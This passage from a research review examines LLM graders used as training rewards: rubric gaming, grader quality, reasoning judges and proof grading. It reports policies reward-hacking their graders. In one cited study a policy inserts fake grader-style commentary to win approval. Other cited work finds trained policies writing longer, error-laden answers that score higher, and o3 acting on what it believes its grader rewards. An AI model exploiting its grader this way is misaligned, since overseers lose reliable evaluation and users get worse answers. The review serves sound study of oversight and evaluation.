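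Within each run, the gap and the panel's reward had a correlation between 0.91 and 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it couldn't show when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested weak-grader runs with policies of three sizes. Stopping at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13% of the best panel reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the training reward's peak. The difference is small because the panel's reward fell slowly after its peak. The gap would be a more useful stopping signal in a run that collapsed, which none of these runs did.

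### A better grader does not repair an incomplete rubric

The self-internalization gap measures how far the policy has absorbed the rubric, which is only useful if the rubric describes a good answer. To test that, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original model's answers with those of the medical policy trained with the strong grader. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. The panel's 1-to-7 ratings without the rubric show where the trained model did worse.

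| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics' contents may explain this. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Only 8.6% rewarded the absence of errors or other faults. Training raised the share of presence criteria that the policy met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Disclaimers, such as advice to consult a professional, rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

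The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Answers that met more presence criteria also contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. The policy seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims, and few criteria penalised false ones.

The comparison without a rubric has its own bias towards the original model, because the panel was instructed to pay special attention to factual correctness and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. No doctor checked the result. The panel's preference for the original model was also weaker on HealthBench questions, where the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. Still, all three panel members rated the trained model as less factually correct, not just wordier.

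Grader quality still mattered. The overall rating fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science with the weak grader, but by only 0.31 in science with the strong one. Even in that best case, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons without the rubric.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same reversal with a different policy, Qwen3-4B, and a different training grader. The policy's score on HealthBench's ordinary criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of criteria, which physicians had agreed on and which were not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The physicians' criteria include, for example, whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

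*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes the problem to adding up criteria, because a policy that misses the one decision that matters can earn the points back with easy extras. Before any training, naming a relevant item in an answer without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. When the same criteria were grouped, with their wording unchanged, so that an answer earned credit only by meeting a whole group, the policy recovered a third of the loss. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none of it.

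Regrouping added no criteria, so missing criteria can't fully explain the problem. The problem also doesn't affect every kind of task. Two graders that saw no rubric preferred the untrained model in medicine, but both preferred the trained one in writing and dialogue. In medicine, a more accurate grader would still have added up the same points, only more accurately.

### Five graders, one policy

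Mahmoud and colleagues compared only two training graders, while Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*. Their training method, RuscaRL, shows part of the rubric to the policy early in training and gradually removes it. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions with each grader and measured the graders' agreement with experts on 940 criteria.

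| Grader | Policy's HealthBench score | Policy's score on LLMEval-Med | Grader's kappa with experts | Grader's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 23.4 | 48.0 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 45.3 | 56.6 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 48.9 | 60.9 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-32B | 56.4 | 65.3 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 56.6 | 65.0 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct | 56.6 | 65.8 | 0.80 | 0.91 |

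Training against the weakest grader, which was the model the policy started from, still produced about two thirds of the largest gain on HealthBench. Graders better than Qwen3-32B added almost no further gain.

Among the mid-range graders, agreement with experts predicted policy scores poorly. Two graders had the same kappa of 0.74, but the policies trained against them scored 48.9 and 56.6. The grader behind the lower-scoring policy had a slightly higher F1. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because repeated runs with Qwen3-32B as the grader had a standard deviation of only 0.4 points.

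Kappa doesn't distinguish passing bad answers from failing good ones. In the table of candidate graders above, Qwen3-30B-A3B passed far too many answers, while GPT-OSS-120B did not. That might explain the difference, but the two teams may have used different versions of the Qwen model, and Zhou and colleagues put one criterion in each prompt while Mahmoud and colleagues put in the whole rubric. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports the same mismatch in creative writing: a grader's accuracy on a fixed test set did not determine the quality of the policy trained against it.

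Other papers also report that the gains level off. In *QUBRIC* (2026), graders with 32 billion and 235 billion parameters and a proprietary frontier model all trained comparable policies. In *EvoLM* (2026), the best policy was trained with a grader of only 1.7 billion parameters. That policy scored 69.3%, against 66.5% to 69.0% for policies trained with larger graders. The policy also learned to write the rubrics, so they could adapt to what a small grader could apply. The differences are small, but they fit the idea that a grader only needs to be good enough to apply its rubric reliably.

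### The grader's ability or its lead over the policy?

How good a grader needs to be may depend on the policy it grades. The experiments so far don't show whether it does, because the better graders were more capable both in absolute terms and relative to the policy. If the damage depends on the grader's absolute ability, a grader that works today will keep working as policies improve, but if it depends on the grader's ability relative to the policy, developers will have to keep replacing the grader.

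Experiments of this kind go back to Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive, so they let a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for the truth. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it and then optimised policies against the imitations. Under reinforcement learning, the true reward followed

true reward = d × (α − β × log d)

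where d is the square root of the policy's divergence from its starting point. The true reward rises, peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and then falls. With larger graders, α stayed about the same and β shrank, so the peak came later and was higher. Gao and colleagues also varied the policy. They had expected a policy with 6 billion parameters to over-optimise much faster than one with 1.2 billion, but the true reward peaked at almost the same distance for both, and the grader overrated both by nearly the same amount.

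#### The case for the lead

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback), write that reward hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". A more general form of this view comes from Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They model oversight as a contest in which each side has an Elo rating, as in chess, and the overseer succeeds with probability

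1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of the overseen model − rating of the overseer)/400))

The overseer's chance of success depends only on the difference between the ratings, so an overseer that is 400 points behind succeeds 9% of the time.

Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on competition mathematics, using the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a grader without reference answers. The grader could solve about 67% of the problems. The policy's accuracy started slightly below that and soon passed it, peaking at 72.6%. Accuracy then declined while reward kept rising. Accuracy reached 77.3% when a program checked the answers instead.

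The policy learned to insert remarks disguised as the grader's own commentary. About 90% of its answers contained such remarks 30% of the way through training. During training, the grader's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When the researchers weakened the grader by switching off its chain of thought and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, the policy exploited it faster.

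The grader's lead over the policy and its absolute ability explain that result equally well, because weakening a grader lowers both. Separating the two requires changing the policy as well.

#### Exploiting a grader that is not behind

A policy can exploit a grader that is no weaker than itself. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3-4B answer school mathematics problems, judge its own answers without a reference answer and train on those judgements. The required answer format suppressed reasoning, which kept accuracy low. The share of answers that the grader passed rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that were correct stayed at about 0.20. A control run that rewarded only correct answers produced no such gap, and accuracy rose slightly.

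Stronger graders that were not used in training also accepted more of the policy's wrong answers after training. Qwen3-14B passed 57% of the policy's wrong answers before training and 77% afterwards. For a panel of three graders from different families, all of which had to agree, the rate rose from 44% to 55%.

Using a for accuracy, and t and f as before for the chances that the grader passes a right and a wrong answer, the amount by which the grader overrates the policy is

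pass rate − accuracy = (1 − a) × f − a × (1 − t)

A grader can overrate a policy by at most 1 − a, where a is the fraction of problems the policy gets right. When the policy was free to reason and got 84% of problems right, the grader overrated it by only 0.09. A more able policy may be better at deceiving a grader, but on a given task it also gives fewer wrong answers that the grader could mark as correct.

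Zhou also found that the grading procedure can matter more than the size of the grader. Qwen3-4B passed 71.9% of wrong answers when the prompt told it to recompute the solution while looking at the policy's answer, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first. A grader that solves the problem independently passes a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false positives can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% here. The method depends on having a final answer to compare, so it is harder to apply to something like a treatment plan, where two sound plans may not match at all.

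#### Twelve pairings

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tried to separate ability from lead by pairing two policies with eight graders in twelve combinations. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the task was again school mathematics without reference answers. The graders answered "yes" or "no" in a single token, with no reasoning.

Wang measured a grader's ability by its discrimination, which is the probability that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. The lead compares this with the policy's accuracy, after converting both by the formula log(x/(1 − x)). The depth of hacking is

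depth = (f late in training − f before training) ÷ (1 − f before training)

It is 0 if the grader passes no more wrong answers than at the start, and 1 if the grader passes all of them. The last column gives the policy's accuracy on new problems before training and after 150 steps.

| Grader | Policy | Discrimination | Lead | Depth of hacking | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 2.7 | 0.37 | 0.33 → 0.33 |
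| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.61 → 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 2.4 | 0.82 | 0.33 → 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 2.4 | 0.67 | 0.33 → 0.30 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 2.3 | 0.85 | 0.33 → 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.61 → 0.59 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 1.9 | 0.83 | 0.33 → 0.11 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 1.9 | 0.99 | 0.33 → 0.02 |
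| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 1.8 | 0.98 | 0.33 → 0.09 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.61 → 0.47 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.61 → 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.61 → 0.43 |

Depth correlated with discrimination at −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Its correlation with the lead was −0.30, and the interval included zero. A grader's size was not a reliable substitute for its ability. Against the same small policy, graders with 7 or 8 billion parameters from three families ended at depths of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

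Wang had also chosen two comparisons in advance. In one, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen grader had a lead of 2.4 over the small policy, and the 7-billion-parameter one had a lead of 1.5 over the larger policy. Hacking reached a depth of 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner with the 3-billion-parameter grader and ended up twice as deep. If the lead determined how long a grader resisted hacking, the 3-billion-parameter grader should have lasted at least as long as the 7-billion-parameter one. The second comparison had a result in the same direction.

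Most of the wrong answers accepted as correct contained ordinary mistakes in fluent prose. In one problem, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen grader accepted the answer.

No pairing raised average accuracy by more than 0.04 at any point, so Wang tested whether the training recipe worked at all by rewarding only correct answers. The larger policy gained 0.054 (interval 0.013 to 0.096), so its failure to improve under the model graders was due to the graders. The smaller policy gained 0.022, with an interval that included zero, so its failure may have had more to do with the recipe.

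#### What the pairings cannot separate

Twelve pairings with small models can't settle the question. The interval for the difference between the two correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00. Wang's measure of the lead is the grader's rescaled discrimination minus a constant for each policy, so with only two policies, the two explanations make very similar predictions. The pairings also share graders and policies, which makes the intervals narrower than they should be.

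More importantly, the grader was at least as large as the policy in eleven of the twelve pairings, whereas Kenton and colleagues were worried about weaker graders. The one smaller grader, Qwen3-0.6B, solved 58.5% of the problems, about as many as its policy did. The policy hacked it no sooner than it hacked a grader of its own size, but both runs ended so close to the maximum that any difference in how heavily the policy hacked them would have been hard to see.

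Mahmoud and colleagues also trained policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters against GPT-4o-mini in medicine. For all three policy sizes, the exploitation rate started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. If the policy's lead over the grader mattered most, the larger policies should have exploited the grader more. Together with Gao and colleagues' results for two policy sizes, this suggests that exploitation depends more on the grader's own ability than on the lead, at least over the range tested so far.

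That range may leave out the policies that matter most. Højmark and colleagues found signs that more training made o3 more inclined to act on what it believed its grader would reward, and a policy that reasons about its grader could gain from being smarter than the grader. A clean test would train policies ranging from much weaker to much stronger than one fixed grader, all on the same task.

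## Do reasoning models grade more accurately?

If exploitation depends mainly on a grader's ability, letting the grader reason before each verdict is one way to improve it without making it larger. Reasoning often improves accuracy, but the gain ranges from nothing to more than ten points, depending on the model and what it has to check.

### What a chain of thought adds

A reasoning grader can write down an intermediate result, such as the total deficit in the bicarbonate question, before it decides whether the recommended dose is right.

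Reasoning similarly helps with compound criteria, because the grader can check each requirement separately. But a reasoning model can still get the verdict wrong. In the training runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B, a reasoning model, marked criteria as met when answers only half met them.

Omissions are easy to overlook because nothing in the answer points to them. A reasoning grader can list the signs of dehydration that a parent needs to know and then check the answer for each one.

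Reasoning can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. A grader that has learned the factor in the bicarbonate formula as 0.03 will calculate a deficit of 78 mEq instead of 780, however long it reasons. Reasoning also adds little when the grader has the official answer, as Lin's examinations showed. In *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026), the small GPT-OSS-20B at low reasoning effort compared final answers with a key and gave the same grade as Gemini 2.5 Pro in 99.25% of 2,000 cases.

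### Training a model to reason about grades

Researchers first got graders to reason by prompting them, then by fine-tuning them on selected examples of good reasoning. In 2025, several groups used reinforcement learning to train graders such as DeepSeek-GRM, JudgeLRM and RM-R1. This kind of training needs a known correct verdict for every example, which is unavailable for most open-ended prompts.

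Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, solved this by producing pairs of answers in which they already knew which was better. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse answer reached the wrong result. For 17,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, a model altered the request and answered the altered version, and they used that as the worse answer to the original request.

During training, the grader reads a prompt and two answers, writes a chain of thought and names the better answer. Its reward is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, with no separate score for the reasoning. GRPO then reinforces the chains of thought that led to right verdicts. The graders learned to list criteria, write their own reference answers and recheck the answers they were grading, using about 500 tokens per chain of thought.

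To stop the grader from favouring a position, the researchers showed it every pair in both orders. In one version, they rewarded the grader only if it was right both times. For a grader with 8 billion parameters, this reduced the share of verdicts that changed with the order from 36.8% to 28.7%. They also trained a pointwise grader, which scores each answer separately and is rewarded if it gives the better answer the higher score. It can't have an order bias, though it gave tied scores to 9.4% of pairs. It ranked 53.8% of pairs correctly, while the best pairwise grader of the same size was right in both orders on 43.9%. This is encouraging for rubric grading, which is normally pointwise.

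The table compares graders on pairs of answers where one is known to be correct and on pairs where a person preferred one. The first three graders started from closely related 70-billion-parameter Llama models.

| Grader | Picks the correct answer | Picks the preferred answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 65.7% | 65.9% |
| Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 71.1% | 66.1% |
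| J1-Llama-70B | 72.9% | 66.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 76.5% | 68.0% |

At this size, training graders to reason improved their judgements of correctness by 5 to 7 points and barely changed their judgements of preference. The gap between the two gains was smaller at 8 billion parameters, where J1 gained 4.5 points on correctness and 3.9 on preference. A later version of *J1* adds a 32-billion-parameter grader that outperforms OpenAI's o3 on some benchmarks.

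Writing before giving a verdict doesn't by itself produce these gains. DeepSeek trained two 27-billion-parameter graders, one that outputs a score directly and one that writes a critique first. The direct scorer picked the correct answer 66.7% of the time and the critique writer 59.8%. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, the Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's general reasoning scored 46.0%, slightly below the ordinary Llama model's 48.6%. J1, which was trained to judge, scored 60.0%. Some of the apparent benefit of reasoning may therefore come from training on the grading task.

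### Graders that run code

Some checks are easier for a program than for a chain of thought. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for a letter written entirely in capitals, with at least 40 O's. Qwen3-8B counted 23 and 20 O's in two answers that actually contained 58 and 60. It also missed the lower-case words in the second answer, and chose that one. A grader that wrote a few lines of Python got both checks right.

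The researchers trained such graders, called TIR-Judge, on about 26,000 examples. A grader earns the full reward only if its verdict is right, its output has the required format, and its code runs without errors in at most three calls. If the verdict is right but either of the other conditions isn't met, the grader earns a tenth as much. On safety and general helpfulness prompts, the format condition also forbids code, so the grader learns when not to use it.

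The next table shows how often three versions of Qwen3-8B scored a correct answer above an incorrect one when they graded each answer separately. The trained version was trained with reinforcement learning and on its own successful attempts, without examples from a stronger model.

| Source of the questions | No code | Code, untrained | Code, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics) | 64.2% | 72.4% | 88.0% |
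| IFEval (precise instructions) | 57.4% | 34.0% | 77.8% |
| MBPP-Plus (programming) | 58.9% | 56.0% | 64.7% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 68.7% | 67.0% | 67.8% |
| GPQA (difficult science) | 56.5% | 54.0% | 53.2% |
| Average | 61.1% | 56.7% | 70.3% |

Without training, access to code lowered the grader's average. After training, the grader improved greatly where it could calculate or count, but didn't improve on the two sets that depend most on knowledge. A code interpreter can verify the arithmetic in a chemistry answer, but it can't determine which reaction takes place.

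Xu and colleagues also trained a text-only version on the same data. The version with code was more accurate on reasoning and precise instructions, but slightly less accurate on chat and safety. So when a rubric for medical advice covers both dose and tone, code might help a grader check the dose but not judge the tone.

### Reasoning on professional criteria

In these tests, the grader picks the better of two answers, whereas a rubric grader decides whether one answer meets one criterion. The most direct evidence on that second task comes from *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025). For this study, 38 professionals wrote 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, and marked answers from o3, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 against 15 to 60 criteria per task, producing 7,347 verdicts. The researchers tested graders on half of them and kept the other half private so that future models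 could not train on it.

The graders without reasoning produced a single token, "Yes" or "No". Reasoning graders could write up to 32,000 tokens first. The overall score subtracts a measure of bias from macro-F1:

overall score = macro-F1 − (largest leniency − smallest leniency)

Here leniency is the grader's pass rate minus the experts' pass rate, calculated separately for each of the three models' answers. If a grader is equally lenient towards all three, the gaps between their pass rates are the same as under the experts' grading. The table shows the effect of switching thinking on, or of raising a GPT-5 model's reasoning effort from minimal to low.

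| Grader | Change | Macro-F1 | Bias | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Thinking on | 75.2 → 74.0 | 5.0 → 3.1 | 70.2 → 70.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Thinking on | 75.2 → 77.3 | 2.4 → 0.7 | 72.8 → 76.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Thinking on | 76.3 → 78.4 | 2.9 → 0.3 | 73.4 → 78.1 |
| GPT-5 | Minimal to low | 77.0 → 78.1 | 5.1 → 1.8 | 71.9 → 76.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | Minimal to low | 73.8 → 76.8 | 7.1 → 2.1 | 66.7 → 74.7 |
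| GPT-5-nano | Minimal to low | 63.2 → 75.4 | 8.2 → 1.8 | 55.0 → 73.6 |

Before rounding, thinking raised the overall score by 0.7 to 4.8 points, and increasing effort from minimal to low raised it by 4.4 to 18.6 points. The smallest model gained the most. For the larger models, much of the improvement came from a reduction in bias. GPT-5 gained only 1.1 points in macro-F1, and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with the experts slightly less often when it thought.

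Raising reasoning effort above "low" did not consistently improve grading. GPT-OSS-120B's macro-F1 rose from 77.3 at low effort to 78.4 at high effort, but its bias rose from 0.6 to 3.0, so its overall score fell. GPT-5-nano followed the same pattern. Both became more lenient mainly towards answers from o3, which is also an OpenAI model. Wang, Jung and colleagues suggest that longer thinking may strengthen a model's preference for answers like its own. The exception was o3 as a grader, which became less biased with more effort but also agreed less with the experts.

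In training, all the answers in a group come from the same policy, so a grader's preference for one company's models can't distort the reward directly. But the grader must be responding to something in how those models write, and the policy could learn to write that way.

The researchers report that greater effort helped most in physics and chemistry and on style criteria. One style criterion requires the answer to round all stock prices and equity values to two decimal places, so the grader has to check every figure. The table gives macro-F1 by type of criterion for two graders.

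| Type of criterion | GPT-5, minimal → high | GPT-OSS-120B, low → high |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 86.8 → 90.2 | 86.0 → 89.5 |
| Chemistry | 68.6 → 68.2 | 67.2 → 68.9 |
| Finance | 71.2 → 69.4 | 72.1 → 69.7 |
| Consulting | 77.5 → 80.9 | 79.0 → 80.8 |
| Style, in any subject | 64.8 → 79.1 | 72.4 → 80.8 |

The gain in physics looks solid, but the gain in chemistry is small or absent, and both graders got worse at finance. The exact size of the gain on style criteria is uncertain because these criteria make up only 3% of the benchmark, which leaves about 110 verdicts in the half the researchers used.

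The choice of model can matter as much as the choice to reason. Kimi K2, which answered in one token, reached a macro-F1 of 77.6. The best reasoning grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 79.2, and several other reasoning graders scored lower than Kimi K2. All of these graders date from 2025. Newer measurements of reasoning effort come from mathematics.

### Grading proofs

Checking a proof is the grading task closest to solving a problem. A false step can look just like a true one, and the grader often has to redo the argument to tell them apart.

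*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) introduces IMO-GradingBench, which contains 1,000 model-written proofs at International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) level, marked by human experts. A grader sees only the problem and the proof and must classify the proof as correct, almost correct, partly correct or incorrect. The benchmark has roughly equal numbers of each, so guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. The best of five reasoning models, o3, was right 54.0% of the time.

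The model that was better at solving such problems was not consistently better at grading them. The version of Gemini Deep Think that reached gold-medal standard at the IMO earned 65.7% of the marks when solving the hardest set of problems, while o3 earned 20.5%. When grading, Gemini put 50.2% of proofs in the right category, fewer than o3, although its mistakes were slightly smaller on average.

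A proof grader can look much more accurate than this when its marks are averaged. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given a reference solution and marking guidelines, graded proofs from 14 models, and its average marks for the models had a correlation of 0.93 with the experts' averages on the harder problems. Each average covers 30 problems, so errors on individual proofs partly cancel. GRPO rewards each answer separately, so accuracy on individual proofs matters more for training.

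#### More effort, with and without a reference solution

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi et al., 2026) tested six reasoning models as graders on IMO-GradingBench and two similar datasets, without giving them reference solutions. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so t − f ranged from about 0.53 to 0.75. Gemini reached 87.7% at low effort. Higher effort made the graders more repeatable but didn't improve Gemini's accuracy.

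The smaller models graded less accurately than the frontier models, mainly because they accepted more flawed proofs. Their false-positive rate was 13.3 points higher, while their rate of rejecting correct proofs was only 1.1 points higher.

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) gave graders a reference solution and measured how often their pass or fail decisions matched a human marker's. On 200 proofs, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human 72% of the time at minimal effort and 84% at its highest setting. The benchmark's pass rates imply that a grader that failed every proof in this sample would have agreed about 69% of the time, only slightly less often than GPT-OSS-120B at minimal effort. On another 200 proofs, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.0% at both its default setting, where it reasoned for about 2,400 tokens, and its high setting, where it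 used about 10,400. Ten of its decisions changed between the two settings, with five mistakes corrected and five new ones made.

GPT-OSS-120B's gain shows that a reference proof leaves the grader with more work than an official final answer does. A correct proof may take a different approach from the reference, so the grader still has to follow it step by step.

#### Comparison with human markers

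Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, built a harder test by planting errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two experts marked the 48 resulting proofs from 0 to 7. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of the difference between the two marks.

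The experts agreed with each other at 0.76. The researchers used thinking versions at high effort where available, but all 14 models stayed below 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without those aids, the best model reached 0.53. The models also tended to grade too generously. With both aids, a majority vote of 16 runs was on average 1.4 points too high for Gemini 3 Pro and 2.2 too high for Kimi K2.5, though it was 0.6 too low for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

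With only 48 proofs, small differences between models mean little. The test is also unusually hard because the errors were planted in correct solutions. These proofs may resemble what the policy writes late in training more than an ordinary sample would, if the policy has learned to write proofs that look right.

Graders that aren't reasoning models can be much less accurate. *MathNet* (2026) had four of them mark one model's answers to 35 olympiad problems. In one setting, human experts accepted 16.7% of the answers, GPT-4.1 accepted 9.7%, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 about 31%, and Llama 4 48.6%. With so few problems, GPT-4.1's difference from the experts could be due to chance, but Llama 4's is too large for that.

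Human markers are not a perfect standard either. On research-level problems in *IMProofBench* (2025), they agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct but only 66.7% on whether the solution contained incorrect logic. Grayzel had GPT-5.5, at a very high reasoning setting, re-mark 40 proofs on which a panel of graders and the human had disagreed, and it agreed with the human on 22. Many of these disputes depended on a convention, such as whether a solver may cite a classical theorem without proving it. A grader needs to be told which convention applies, because it can't work that out by thinking longer.

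### How reasoning leads to wrong verdicts

Naik and colleagues read cases in which graders had accepted flawed proofs and found two recurring patterns. Sometimes the grader repeated the flawed step in its own reasoning and declared it valid. At other times it noticed a gap, invented the missing argument and passed the proof as though the solver had supplied it. A model trained to solve problems may be especially prone to the second mistake, because solving requires filling gaps.

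One of their remedies uses this habit by telling the grader to repair the proof, then fail it if the repair was more than trivial. This was one of 12 prompts that told GPT-OSS-120B to check proofs in different ways. For 137 of 140 flawed proofs, at least one prompt led the model to the actual error. No single prompt worked for all 137, and some were too strict to use alone, causing the model to reject up to 37.3% of correct proofs. Still, the model could evidently do most of the necessary mathematics when prompted to make the right kind of check.

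Zhou's experiment on school mathematics also supports this, since the grader passed far fewer wrong answers when it had to give its own answer first. A grader that starts its chain of thought from someone else's argument can easily reach the same conclusion.

Reasoning can also make a grader too harsh. When Naik and colleagues used a prompt that required strict step-by-step evaluation, GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy at high effort dropped by 27.3%. The prompt made graders reject correct proofs, possibly because they penalized local gaps that other parts of the proof filled.

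Extra guidance doesn't always prevent reasoning errors. In the tests by Ospanov and colleagues, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B agreed less with the experts when they had the reference solution and marking scheme than when they had neither. The smaller models often failed to follow the reference solution and made things up instead.

A chain of thought may also justify a verdict that the grader reached for other reasons. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes earlier research in which graders preferred eloquent but less accurate answers and justified the choice by praising the style. Ospanov and colleagues use the fact that a model will argue for any verdict by having it write a defence of every mark from 0 to 7. The model then repeatedly judges how fair the defences are and chooses the mark with the best support. Agreement with the experts was 26.4% higher, in relative terms, than with an earlier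 grading method.

A stronger model is not necessarily a more neutral grader. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found that most graders, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were highly susceptible to several of the 12 biases it tested. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was harsher than the average grader on every model's answers except its own, which it marked 0.41 points higher than average. Neither result isolates the effect of reasoning.

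### When reasoning raises accuracy

Reasoning helps most when a criterion takes several steps to check and the grader knows how to do each one. In a rubric for advice about a sick child, "recommends a safe dose for the child's weight" is such a criterion if the grader knows the dose per kilogram. Reasoning adds little for "advises small, frequent sips", which the grader can check with one look at the answer. "Explains the risks in a reassuring way" is mostly a matter of preference, and J1's larger grader gained almost nothing on preference judgments.

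How much extra reasoning improves a grader also depends on where the grader starts. A small model that answers immediately has the most room to improve, while a frontier model at its default setting may already do all the checking that helps. For models in between, the benefit varies, so a designer has to measure it by running the same grader at two effort levels on answers that experts have marked.

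That comparison should count false positives separately for each type of criterion. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with ProfBench's experts more often at high reasoning effort, but it also became more lenient towards one model's answers, and a single agreement figure would have shown only the improvement. For criteria with a definite answer, the grader should also work out its own answer before it reads the policy's. Otherwise it may use the extra reasoning to defend the policy's mistake.

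## Does training against a reasoning grader produce better models?

Reasoning often makes a grader more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but a grader used in training has to score answers from a policy that is adapting to it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test so far of whether the advantage carries over to training.

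### Graders that copy a gold standard

Like Gao and colleagues, Liu and colleagues used a strong model in place of human judgement. Their gold standard was GPT-OSS-120B at high reasoning effort, the model that Mahmoud and colleagues used as their strong training grader. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and Liu and colleagues trained smaller Qwen3 models (1.7 to 14 billion parameters) to reproduce its scores.

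The non-reasoning graders learned to output a score and nothing else. The reasoning graders first learned to imitate the gold standard's chains of thought as well as its scores, a technique known as distillation. They then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

reward = (81 − (grader's score − gold standard's score)²) ÷ 81

where 81 is the largest possible squared error. If the gold standard gives an answer 7, a grader earns 1 for saying 7, 0.95 for saying 5 and 0.56 for saying 1. An invalid score earns −1. This second stage mostly fixed the graders' output format: malformed outputs fell from 5–10% to less than 1%.

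Liu and colleagues used these graders to train three policies (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct) with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. The reward was the grader's expected score, which produces fewer ties than whole-number scores. For example, a grader that gave a 60% probability to 7 and 40% to 8 returned 7.4. The gold standard then scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts, but it never supplied the reward.

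### Which graders the policies hacked

The policies hacked all four non-reasoning graders. Their reward climbed, in most runs to the maximum of 9, while their scores from the gold standard rose at first and then fell. Larger graders took longer to hack and led to higher peak gold-standard scores, but the policies eventually hacked even the 14-billion-parameter grader. Penalising the policy for drifting from its starting point didn't prevent this at any of the four strengths the researchers tried.

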